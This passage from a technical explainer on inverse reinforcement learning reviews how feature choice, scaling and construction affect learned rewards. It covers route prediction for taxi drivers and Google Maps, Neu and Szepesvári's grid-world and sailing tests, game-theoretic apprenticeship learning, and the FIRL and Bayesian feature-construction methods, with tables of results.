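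| Turns, by number | Hard left 1, soft left 3, soft right 5, hard right 0, no turn 25, U-turn 0 |

The simplest competing model assumed that drivers take the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, used weights chosen to make each driver's route beat the alternatives by a clear margin. An action-based model applied an exponential formula to the choice of turn at each intersection, which can distort the probabilities of whole routes. If three routes are equally good but two of them begin with the same turn, the action-based model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, whereas maximum entropy IRL gives all three the same probability of one third.

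| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips matching at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

All the methods that learned weights predicted routes better than assuming that drivers only want to save time. Maximum margin planning matched 2.9 percentage points more of the real route's distance than the fastest route did, and maximum entropy IRL matched another 3.5 points. The choice of method therefore mattered about as much as learning weights at all. Still, almost half of maximum entropy IRL's predictions differed from the real route by more than a tenth of the distance.

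Features also let the model apply what it learned on one road to others. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues predicted 55,725 decisions at intersections. The maximum entropy model, without information about traffic or the time, predicted 91.0% of them correctly, compared with 86.2% for the best model that only counted what drivers had done there before. More detail could make a counting model much less accurate. When the researchers divided possible destinations into a grid of four million cells, its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3% because it rarely had enough past trips to the same cell.

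Ziebart and colleagues converted their weights into seconds, taking a mile of interstate at 65 mph as the standard. The converted weights show how much time the drivers would give up to avoid a hard left turn or a mile of local road. But the features record the length of every trip three times. In the example, the road-type, speed and lane counts each add up to 5.6 miles. As with length and fuel in the petrol car, the trips do not determine how the weight on length is divided among the three counts, so only the difference between two road types' weights is meaningful. Interstates also tend to be fast and have several lanes, so even the differences may be hard to attribute to one group of features.

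### What the taxi drivers cared about

Ziebart and colleagues asked the taxi drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.50 for accidents, 4.42 for construction, 4.31 for the time of day, 4.27 for sporting events and 3.62 for weather. The original feature list included none of these. Yet Ziebart and colleagues had written in 2007 that their model recommended routes using some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. Because the model had no feature for traffic, these tricks could affect its weights only as general preferences, such as a dislike of certain types of road.

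For the companion paper, they added accidents, congestion and closures from a traffic service that they checked every 15 minutes. They also made copies of features, with each copy applying only at certain times of day or on certain days, so that the interstate could have a lower reward during rush hour. Accuracy at intersections rose from 91.0% to 93.2%, about a quarter fewer errors. The features still did not include sporting events or weather.

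The gain on whole routes looks larger. Shared distance rises from 78.79% with the small list to 82.6% with the extended one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later reported both results in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. The two test sets seem to have been about equally hard, since the fastest-route model scored 72.4% on one and 72.5% on the other. But the later model trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the gain can't all be attributed to the new features. The intersection scores are better evidence of what those features contributed, because they come from a single study.

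The 25 drivers may also have had different preferences from each other, but the researchers fitted one set of weights to all of them. Their survey of 21 students suggested that tastes differ widely. For one familiar journey, no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any conditions. Nine students disliked exploring unfamiliar areas and eight liked it. The list had no feature for unfamiliarity, and a shared weight for one would have been close to zero, because these preferences would nearly cancel out.

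The tests also used the same drivers and city throughout. Success on held-out trips is evidence that the learned reward can predict routes, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cautions that a reward that reproduces current routes may still fail to predict how people would respond to a toll or a road closure.

### One weight for every road

Ziebart and colleagues gave each road segment its own feature, to partly account for drivers' reasons for choosing a road that the researchers couldn't list. A road could then be more or less attractive than its type, speed and lanes implied. They did not report separately how much this helped, but a much larger study has since tested the idea.

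*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used 110 million training routes and a road network with about 200 million states. The features it lists include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. The researchers compared several kinds of reward in nine cities and counted how often the predicted car route matched the real one exactly. The learned rewards in the table were all learned with the same algorithm, which is related to maximum entropy IRL but faster.

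| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned linear reward | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
| A separate weight for every link in the network | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.3% |

The learned linear reward beat the hand-tuned one by 2.8 points, which supports the original argument for having people choose the features and a program learn the weights. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network added less than a point, while giving each link its own weight added almost four. Most of the improvement therefore came from facts about particular roads that the features had missed or recorded wrongly. For example, the map data marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the features gave it too low a reward. The road's own weight corrected the error.

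However, each of these weights gives no information about other roads, and 360 million weights are too many for anyone to read. The separate weights alone also gave real routes much lower probabilities than the linear reward did, but this problem disappeared when the researchers combined them with the neural network.

### Readable weights in recent work

Hand-chosen features remain common where data are scarce or people want to inspect the result. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) cites studies that used learned weights to explain departure times, pedestrian crossings and interactions in mixed traffic. *HAD-Gen* (2025) models varied driving behaviour to generate traffic scenarios, using maximum entropy IRL to fit a linear reward on chosen features.

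In robotics, the approach can work with little data. For *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded 409 minutes of ten pairs of people driving small one-person vehicles along an office corridor while talking, but fitted the weights to only 900 sampled decisions. Each feature measures how far the vehicle is from a preferred value, such as a separation of about 1.4 metres, and the researchers scaled the features so that equal weights mean equal influence. Drifting sideways from the lane has a weight of 6.00 and failing to ride abreast has a weight of 0.53, so lane-keeping counts about 11 times as much as riding abreast.

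Morales and Ferreri also dealt with duplication by hand, giving zero weight to how far one vehicle is ahead of the other because the distance and angle between them already determine it. To check whether the preferences held for other people, they refitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair of drivers each time. The left-out drivers' actual moves ranked at 0.898 on average among the moves the planner considered.

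In simulation, the vehicles stayed in a formation suited to conversation 81% to 92% of the time in a clear corridor, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers. But the vehicles kept to one formation, whereas the people alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding further apart, side by side. This is probably partly because of the choice of features. Each feature favours a single value for the current surroundings, so the reward cannot easily represent a preference for two formations in the same corridor.

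## Rescaled and noisy features in a grid world

Features can mislead the learner, even when none are missing, if they are in unsuitable units or measured inaccurately. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) tested this by deliberately altering a working set of features and measuring how far each learner's behaviour departed from the expert's.

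The grid world had 10 by 10 cells and four possible moves, each of which succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The learner usually saw ten demonstrations of 100 steps each from an expert who followed the optimal policy.

Neu and Szepesvári compared three conditions. In the first, the learner received the five features that made up the reward. In the second, they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so each new feature was a blend of all five. In the third, they added random noise to each feature, up to half its maximum value in either direction.

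They scored each policy by its squared difference from the expert's:

J(π) = Σ d(s) · (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))²,

where the sum runs over all states and actions and d(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s. If both policies always choose a single action in each state, every disagreement adds 1 for the expert's action and 1 for the learner's. The error is then twice the share of the expert's time spent in states where the two disagree, so an error of 0.0473 means disagreement about 2.4% of the time.

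| Mean error (deviation) | Original features | Mixed features | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |

Max-margin is Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The other three are versions of Neu and Szepesvári's method that differ only in how they adjust the weights.

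### What mixing and noise did

The mixed features are the most informative case because they contain the same information as the originals, so the learner can still express any reward it could before by using different weights. Suppose the learner receives 0.9φ₁ + 0.8φ₂ and 0.8φ₁ + 0.9φ₂ instead of the original features φ₁ and φ₂. If the true reward is 0.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂, weights of 5 and −5 on the new features reproduce it exactly.

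A policy that matches the expert exactly on the new features also matches it exactly on the old ones, so mixing the features would be harmless if the learner had unlimited data and matched the expert exactly. In practice, the learner stops when the match is close enough, and mixing changes which policies are close enough. Two policies whose totals differ by 1 and −1 on the original features differ by only 0.1 and −0.1 on the mixed ones, although the difference in their true reward is unchanged.

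Neu and Szepesvári concluded that mixing the features badly hurts max-margin. The rise in its average error, from 0.0473 to 0.0702, is weak evidence because the standard deviation with the original features is three times the mean. If that mean comes from ten runs, like their learning curves for the original features, one run with an error of 0.47 and nine with no error would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. The mixed features have a higher mean but a much smaller standard deviation, which suggests that most runs had moderate errors. The contrast with natural gradients, which made no errors on the mixed features, is clearer evidence.

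Noise did more damage, since the true reward was no longer an exact weighted sum of the learner's features. Max-margin's error rose to 0.2473, meaning it disagreed with the expert about 12% of the time, while natural gradients disagreed less than 1% of the time. The deviations are again large. Plain gradients also did badly, although they minimise the same error as natural gradients, so copying the expert's actions was not enough to learn well. The way the learner adjusted the weights also mattered. RPROP, a standard method that gives each weight its own step size, did almost as well as natural gradients.

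The scoring favours Neu and Szepesvári's method, which is designed to minimise this error. Max-margin aims to earn as much reward as the expert, but the scoring counts a policy as wrong even if it reaches the same goal by an equally good route. However, they scored max-margin on the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which makes it look better than it would in practice. Max-margin also matched the gradient methods on the original features when it had enough demonstrations.

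### Does the guarantee depend on the units?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is that a learner whose feature totals are within ε of the expert's will earn nearly as much reward. Neu and Szepesvári argued that this holds only if the learner's features have the same scale as those in the true reward, and this objection motivated the experiment.

Their example has two features with true weights of equal size, √2/2 or about 0.71, so that the weight vector has length 1. Let the first feature record collisions, with a negative weight, and the second record driving in the right lane, with a positive one. The expert never collides and has a right-lane total of φ_E,2. The learner matches the right-lane total exactly but has a collision total of ε. (The original example uses a positive weight and a total of −ε, which is impossible for features between 0 and 1, but reversing both signs leaves the calculation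 unchanged. The paper also gives the learner's second total as 0, apparently by mistake, since the algebra requires it to equal the expert's.)

Now multiply the two features in the true reward by λ₁ and λ₂, while the learner goes on matching the unscaled versions. The values become

expert: 0.71 · λ₂φ_E,2

learner: 0.71 · (λ₂φ_E,2 − λ₁ε)

and dividing the second by the first gives

learner / expert = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/φ_E,2.

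With ε = 0.1 and φ_E,2 = 10, the same learner behaviour earns 99% of the expert's reward when the two scales are equal, 90% when λ₁/λ₂ = 10, and nothing when λ₁/λ₂ = 100. When λ₁/λ₂ = 1,000, it earns −9 times the expert's reward.

If λ₁ grows, the example breaks the theorem's assumption that the total size of the weights is at most 1, because multiplying a feature in the true reward by 1,000 is the same as multiplying its weight by 1,000 in the learner's units. If the weight vector has length B, the difference in value can be as large as Bε.

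The ratio can also fall sharply when the assumption holds. If λ₁ stays at 1 and λ₂ shrinks to 0.001, the learner earns 0.07 less than the expert, which is within the guaranteed 0.1. The ratio is still −9 because the expert earns only 0.007. Abbeel and Ng's theorem bounds the difference between the two values but not their ratio.

The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it limits its use. If the weights have length B, the learner must match the expert to within ε/B to get the original guarantee, and the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with B². Weights that are ten times too large make the bound a hundred times larger. A designer who doesn't know how large the weights are can't tell whether the match is close enough for the guarantee to hold.

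Dividing the whole reward by B satisfies the assumption without changing the best policy, but a loss of ε in the new units is a loss of Bε in the old ones. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that "ε-optimal" has no fixed meaning until the scale of the reward is set. Any policy is within ε of the best if the reward is scaled down enough.

Neu and a co-author's argument about feature scaling concerns approximate feature matching, and they designed their own IRL method to avoid the problem. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, credits them with a proof that the accuracy of IRL is closely tied to the scaling of the features.

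### Fitting actions with natural gradients

Neu and Szepesvári's method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. Unlike direct copying, it produces a reward that guides the learner in states the expert rarely visits.

1. Start with some weights and compute Q(s, a), the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
2. Turn these values into a policy by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). A large β makes the policy choose the best action nearly every time.
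3. Compare this policy with the expert's recorded actions, using the squared error above.
4. Change the weights to reduce the error, and go back to step 1.

To take step 4, the learner must know how each weight affects Q. Raising a feature's weight raises Q(s, a) in proportion to the discounted total of that feature after action a, so the learner computes one such total per feature. The best policy can switch abruptly as the weights change, and the gradient may not exist at the weights where it switches. Neu and Szepesvári prove that the gradient exists for almost all weights.

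An ordinary gradient step depends on the features' units. If a designer changes a feature's units so that its values become ten times as large, the same reward needs a weight one-tenth the size, and each adjustment to that weight should shrink by the same factor. But the error becomes ten times as sensitive to the weight, so the ordinary gradient step grows tenfold, making it 100 times too large.

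The natural gradient corrects this by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy. If H is the table of derivatives of every action probability with respect to every weight, the natural gradient is

(HᵀH)⁻¹ ∇J.

In the example, HᵀH grows by a factor of 100 and the ordinary gradient by a factor of 10. Dividing the gradient by HᵀH gives an adjustment one-tenth the original size, as required. The same correction works for blends of features, because HᵀH also measures how the effects of different weights overlap. With very small steps, the learner passes through the same sequence of policies no matter how the designer parameterises the reward.

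For linear mixing, this holds even for larger steps if the learner starts from the equivalent reward. Natural gradients had an error of 0.0051 on the original features and 0 on the mixed ones. This gap therefore probably comes from differences between the runs, and gaps of that size in the table deserve little attention.

Natural gradients do not solve the problem of duplicate features. When one feature copies another, HᵀH has no inverse, so Neu and Szepesvári use a generalised inverse, which gives the shortest of the equivalent steps. In the petrol-car example, the learner would still end up with weights of −0.2 on length and −0.4 on fuel.

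### Costs and the sailing test

The learner has to solve a complete planning problem each time it changes the weights. Max-margin also has to solve one in each round, and Neu and Szepesvári call this a significant barrier to using either method. They assume that the learner observes the state, and they leave open whether their method works when the state space is too large for exact calculation.

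In the later paper *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) acknowledge that the error generally isn't convex, so the search can get stuck in a poor solution. They expect the method to work better when the expert's behaviour contains little noise. The method also lacks a guarantee like Abbeel and Ng's about the reward the learner will earn.

The other test in the 2007 paper used a sailing problem, in which a boat must cross a lake as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. At each waypoint the sailor chooses one of eight directions. The reward had six features, with weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3. The −100,000 weight effectively forbids sailing straight into the wind. Averaged over five runs on a 4-by-4 lake, the policy learned with natural gradients chose the wrong action in a smaller fraction of states than the policy learned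 with max-margin.

The weights make this a test of scale, although Neu and Szepesvári did not present it as one. Dividing the weights by their absolute total of 100,013 satisfies Abbeel and Ng's assumption, but it shrinks the largest of the five ordinary penalties to 0.00004. Even a tolerance of 0.01 then allows a loss of about 1,000 in the original units, while the penalty for an ordinary leg is only a few units. A policy learned by max-margin could therefore meet the guarantee by avoiding the forbidden course, even if it sailed badly in every other respect. Both problems are also very small, a 4-by-4 lake and a 10-by-10 grid, and in both the researchers generated the expert's behaviour from a known reward.

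### Assuming the sign of each weight

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use a different kind of prior knowledge. Designers often know whether a feature is good or bad, even if they can't say by how much. Syed and Schapire define every feature so that more of it is better, and require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1.

They then treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert:

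v\* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

The opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The learner can score zero by copying the expert, so v\* is never negative, and it is positive whenever some policy beats the expert on every feature.

The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does poorly compared with the expert. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. For k features, the required number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

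Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast. One expert drove at top speed and collided 1.1 times per second. The projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while their method produced a policy that drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and left the road. The projection algorithm reproduced this behavior too, but their method produced a policy that drove at medium speed, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Their method gave the same result with no demonstrations, so the improvement over the bad expert came from the signs of the features.

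These signs can also be wrong for a particular driver. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver wanted to hit cars, and a reward that can only penalize collisions could never represent that preference. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. The game's value then falls to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

Scale still matters even when the signs are known. An exact solution of the game does at least as well as the expert on every feature, even if the designer stretches any of them. But the algorithm only approximates that solution, and a small shortfall on one feature can greatly reduce the true reward if that feature's true weight is much larger than 1 in the chosen units, as in the collision example.

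### Normalisation and a later comparison

The usual way to handle awkward units is to divide each feature by its range or standard deviation. *Scale Invariant Monte Carlo under Linear Function Approximation with Curvature based step-size* (2021) describes such scaling as common practice across machine learning. Abbeel and Ng's requirement that features lie between 0 and 1 is a form of this scaling. Subtracting a constant is also often harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), whose method infers a designer's intentions from the reward they wrote, proves that shifting the features by a constant does not change the weights this method infers.

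Normalising each feature separately would undo an accidental switch from metres to kilometres. It would not undo Neu and Szepesvári's mixing, because the mixed features would still be correlated. Whitening, which also removes correlations between features, would deal with the mixing but not with the noise. Neither method shows how much a feature matters. Collisions and lane position, for example, can both range from 0 to 1 while their true weights differ by a factor of a thousand.

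In their parsing paper, Neu and Szepesvári warned that most of the IRL methods they compared were sensitive to scale, but not their own method or maximum entropy IRL, which both compare probability distributions instead of feature totals. They trained programs to work out the grammatical structure of newspaper sentences, using 3,392 weights for different grammar rules. On a standard accuracy measure out of 100, projection scored 76.8, while a simple statistical baseline scored 84.5. Maximum entropy IRL scored 87.3 and their own method 88.0.

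This test was much larger than the grid world, but it provides little evidence about the effect of feature scale, because the features all recorded which grammar rule the parser applied and so had the same units. Neu and Szepesvári also ran projection without its final mixing step, because they wanted a parser that always gave the same answer. Maximum margin planning, one of the methods they had called sensitive to scale, scored 87.9.

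Even the two exempt methods can become sensitive to scale if a designer adds a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. Neu and Szepesvári's best parser, which scored 88.6, used a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Blending the two features as above would make this penalty 100 times as large for the same reward.

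## Building features from components on a simulated highway

Better scaling or a better algorithm can only improve the weights on the features a learner already has, and some preferences can't be represented by any choice of those weights. Suppose a driver's reward is 1 for driving fast on an open road, −2 for driving fast near police, and 0 for driving slowly anywhere. The learner has one feature for driving fast and another for being near police. A weighted sum of these features has only one weight for speed, so driving fast must change the reward by the same amount in both places. The learned immediate reward will therefore favor speeding either everywhere or nowhere.

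One more feature solves the problem. It is the logical conjunction of the two simpler ones, equal to 1 when the car is both fast and near police, and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 on driving fast, 0 on being near police and −3 on the conjunction, the reward is exactly right, since driving fast near police now gives a reward of 1 − 3 = −2.

A designer who thought of this conjunction could add it by hand, but there are too many possible conjunctions to add them all. Each yes-or-no feature can be included in a conjunction, negated (as in "not near police") or left out, so 31 such features allow up to 3³¹ conjunctions, or about 600 trillion. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposed FIRL, an algorithm that searches for the useful ones. The designer supplies a large collection of simple component features, many of which may be irrelevant,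 and FIRL builds conjunctions of those that help to explain the expert's behaviour.

### How FIRL builds a feature

FIRL alternates between finding a reward and finding features to describe it.

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and departs as little as possible from a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree that predicts this reward from the component features.
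3. Make each leaf of the tree a new feature, and go back to step 1.

The reward in step 1 is a separate number for each state, so it can go beyond what the current features can express, at a price. If Φ is the current set of features, the learner minimises

‖R − Proj_Φ(R)‖²,

where Proj_Φ(R) is the weighted sum of those features that comes closest to R. The places where R has to depart from the current features are the places where those features are inadequate.

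Step 1 must also exclude the trivial reward of zero everywhere. In the lecture slides *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Cevher describes one remedy, which is to look for a reward that puts the expert's action as far ahead of the second-best action as possible. The made-up example below simply requires a lead of 1.

The road has ten positions, eight open and two near police. Four of the open positions and one of those near police are in the middle lane. At each position the driver chooses to go fast or slow, which gives 20 states. Only the immediate reward counts. The driver goes fast on the open road and slow near police.

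The learner starts with a single feature that equals 1 everywhere, so it looks for the reward closest to a constant. At each position, the reward for the chosen speed must exceed the reward for the other by 1. The smallest change from a constant that achieves this raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5.

| | Open road (8 positions) | Near police (2 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | +0.5 | −0.5 |
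| Slow | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A regression tree sorts the states with a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the average reward in each resulting group. At each step it uses the test that leaves the smallest squared error. Before any test, the average is 0 and the total squared error is 20 × 0.25 = 5. A test for "fast" produces one group with eight rewards of +0.5 and two of −0.5, averaging 0.3, and another group with the signs reversed. This reduces the error to 3.2. A test for "near police" or "middle lane" would leave it at 5, because both groups would still average 0. The tree therefore tests for speed first. Within each of the two groups, a test for "near police" then removes all the remaining error, so a further test for "middle lane" would not improve the predictions.

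The finished tree has four leaves, each the conjunction of the tests that lead to it. The leaf "fast and near police" has a reward of −0.5. When the learner returns to step 1, a weighted sum of the four leaves already makes the driver's choices optimal, so it can stop. On a real problem, the learner needs more rounds, in which it splits leaves where the reward still varies and merges leaves with similar rewards.

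The learned reward is consistent with every choice the driver made, but it differs from the driver's true reward. It assigns the same value to driving slowly near police as to driving fast on the open road, although the true rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. The driver chose only a speed at each position, so the demonstrations contain no information about how rewards compare between positions.

The tree is also limited because it puts every state in exactly one leaf. This works well for a rule with an exception but badly for preferences that add up. If three unrelated yes-or-no facts each add a bonus, a linear reward needs three weights, while a tree needs eight leaves, each with fewer states from which to estimate a reward.

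### The highway test

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts who liked to drive fast. The "lawful" driver did not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" did not speed near police cars. The car could change its speed, unlike the one in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. The components included indicators for individual speeds and lanes, and many distractors irrelevant to both drivers' rewards.

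The experiment compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and with maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006. Maximum margin planning requires the expert's path to earn more reward than any alternative, by a margin that grows as the two paths differ more. If one path differs from the expert's at three steps and another at nine, the expert's path might have to earn at least 3 more than the first and 9 more than the second. To find the alternative that comes closest to breaking this requirement, the learner adds a bonus to every state off the expert's path and plans the best route under the adjusted reward. If that route scores higher than the expert's path, the learner adjusts each weight in proportion to the expert's total for that feature minus the route's, much as in maximum entropy IRL. A small penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit.

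In the results, misprediction is the percentage of cases in which the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's, and distance is the gap between the two policies' feature expectations.

| | Lawful: misprediction | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
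| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

The methods differed most clearly in speed. FIRL drove almost as fast as the lawful expert and matched the outlaw's speed, while both linear methods drove at close to speed 1, no faster than the random baseline. In Levine and colleagues' videos, recorded on a stretch of highway not used for training, the maximum margin policy drives normally for a short distance and then slows to speed 1.

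For the lawful driver, FIRL mispredicts the expert's action only about four percentage points less often than maximum margin planning, and it still disagrees with the expert in more than a fifth of cases. Many of those disagreements are probably harmless, such as changing lanes a moment earlier. FIRL's feature expectations are more than four times closer to the expert's than those of maximum margin planning, so its disagreements have much less effect on how it drives overall.

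Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did surprisingly poorly, with a distance almost as large as the random baseline's. It should be able to match the expert's feature expectations even when the true reward isn't linear, because the expert's own policy achieves them. A reward that depends on conjunctions therefore can't alone explain the result. The expert's feature expectations might have been estimated inaccurately, or the evaluation might have scored a single policy from the algorithm's collection, when the guarantee applies to a mixture of them.

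### Irrelevant features or missing conjunctions

The linear methods in this test could not represent the drivers' rules, and they also had to find the few useful components among many useless ones.

Irrelevant features can mislead the learner when they happen to coincide with the expert's behavior. Suppose an expert slows down on ten separate occasions, and an irrelevant component, such as whether a motorcycle is somewhere behind, is true half the time. The chance that it is true on all ten occasions or false on all ten is 2/1,024, so one such component is unlikely to cause trouble. But with 1,000 of them, about two will have the same value every time the expert slows down, and the learner can't tell them from the real reason using the demonstrations. On the next stretch of road, where the coincidence no longer holds, the learner slows down in the wrong places.

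Weaker coincidences also add up. If a learner gives each of 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features a random weight of about 0.1, two states that differ in half of them will typically differ in reward by about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7, because of those features alone. That is enough to hide many real preferences. The effect is smaller with fewer irrelevant features, which may be why Kusaka and colleagues saw almost no harm in their heating simulation, where they added at most five.

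To help separate the two handicaps, Levine and colleagues published a supplementary test with MMPBoost, an extension of maximum margin planning that can build new features. MMPBoost first learns a linear reward from the given features. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states on the expert's path from states on the best path under the current adjusted reward. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, and the process repeats. In this test, the classifier was a decision tree up to five levels deep. Since each branch can combine up to five conditions, MMPBoost can represent a rule like "fast and near police".

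MMPBoost has no step for discarding irrelevant features, so the researchers also ran two versions that started with only one feature, either the indicator for speed 1 or the indicator for the middle lane. The other features could enter only as parts of later classifiers. These two versions ran for 16 rounds and the standard one for 8.

| | Lawful: misprediction | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Distance | Average speed |
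|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost from speed 1 | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost from middle lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| Standard MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |

Standard MMPBoost could form conjunctions but did no better than plain maximum margin planning, so being able to represent the rule was not enough while all the distractors were in the list from the beginning. Withholding the distractors closed between a quarter and two fifths of the gap in distance between standard MMPBoost and FIRL, whichever feature the learner started with. The choice of starting feature mattered much more for speed than for distance.

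Most of the gap remained. The version that started from speed 1 matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but its lawful policy sometimes sped in the right lane. Its outlaw policy often sped near police cars, which fits with an average speed above the expert's. Starting from the middle lane, the lawful policy drove at speed 4 in the right lane and eventually slowed to speed 1 permanently. Neither version had learned the rule that defined its driver. Levine and colleagues suggest that this is because MMPBoost's classifiers compare states on only two paths, while FIRL's optimisation takes the whole state space into account, including the wider consequences of a new feature.

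The test does not separate the two causes cleanly. The middle-lane indicator may be relevant to the lawful driver, whose rule is about lanes, and the distractors could still get into the classifiers later. Two simpler runs of maximum margin planning would have been more informative, one with only the relevant components and one with the full list plus the right conjunctions, written by hand. If the first failed and the second succeeded, the missing conjunctions would be the cause.

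FIRL's inventors ran all these comparisons and chose the competing methods' settings after trying several. They also helped MMPBoost by starting one version from the speed 1 indicator, because they had seen the other methods wrongly drive at that speed. An ordinary user would not have that hint. The results include no measure of variation, so small differences, such as the 0.6-point gap in misprediction between FIRL and the best MMPBoost version for the outlaw, may be due to chance.

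### A prior over conjunctions

FIRL produces a single tree and doesn't measure how likely other sets of features are. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) treat the features as unknown. They give every possible set of conjunctions a prior probability, which expresses how plausible the set is before the demonstrations are seen, and then update these probabilities using the expert's behaviour.

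Since nobody knows in advance how many conjunctions the reward needs, they use a prior that places no limit on the number. It is the Indian buffet process, named after diners who choose from an endless row of dishes. Here the components are the diners and the conjunctions are the dishes. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with a probability equal to the number of earlier components in it, divided by m. It then starts a random number of new conjunctions, averaging α/m, where α is a setting that the designer chooses. The expected number of conjunctions for M components is

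α (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

With α = 1 and 31 components, this comes to about four conjunctions out of 600 trillion possible. The prior also negates each included component with probability one half. Each component has a separate switch that, when off, removes it from every conjunction. The prior favours leaving most of these switches off, which is how the method deals with distractors.

Choi and Kim judge how well a reward explains the demonstrations by assuming that the expert chooses actions with the same exponential rule as the policies in Neu and Szepesvári's method, so an occasional mistake by the expert makes a reward less probable but doesn't rule it out.

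A sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change, such as negating a component, adding one to a conjunction, creating a new conjunction or adjusting a weight. The rule for accepting changes makes the algorithm spend more time on sets of features that explain the demonstrations well and are plausible under the prior. Choi and Kim average the rewards from all the samples to choose a policy, and use the most probable sample when they want a readable list of features.

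The drawback is the amount of computation, because each proposed change to the reward requires computing new optimal values. This repeated planning remains an obstacle to building features more generally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) say that it complicates using boosting and neural networks in IRL, and propose replacing it with ordinary classification and regression.

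### Results against FIRL

Choi and Kim first compared the two methods in "objectworld", a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Each component records whether the nearest object of a given colour is closer than a given distance, so four colours produce 128 components. The true reward was 0 in every cell 3 or more cells from colour 1. In cells closer than that, it was 1 if colour 2 was less than 2 cells away and −2 otherwise.

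They scored each method by how much true reward its policy lost compared with the best policy, averaged over all starting states. They measured this in ten training grids and in ten new grids for each training grid. Their method lost less reward than FIRL and about the same as a method with a nonlinear Gaussian-process reward. When they made the expert act at random a fifth of the time, their method beat both.

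It also needed 4 features, compared with FIRL's 21. Choi and Kim say FIRL performed worse mainly because it allows only one feature per state, while their method can apply several at once.

| Learned weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
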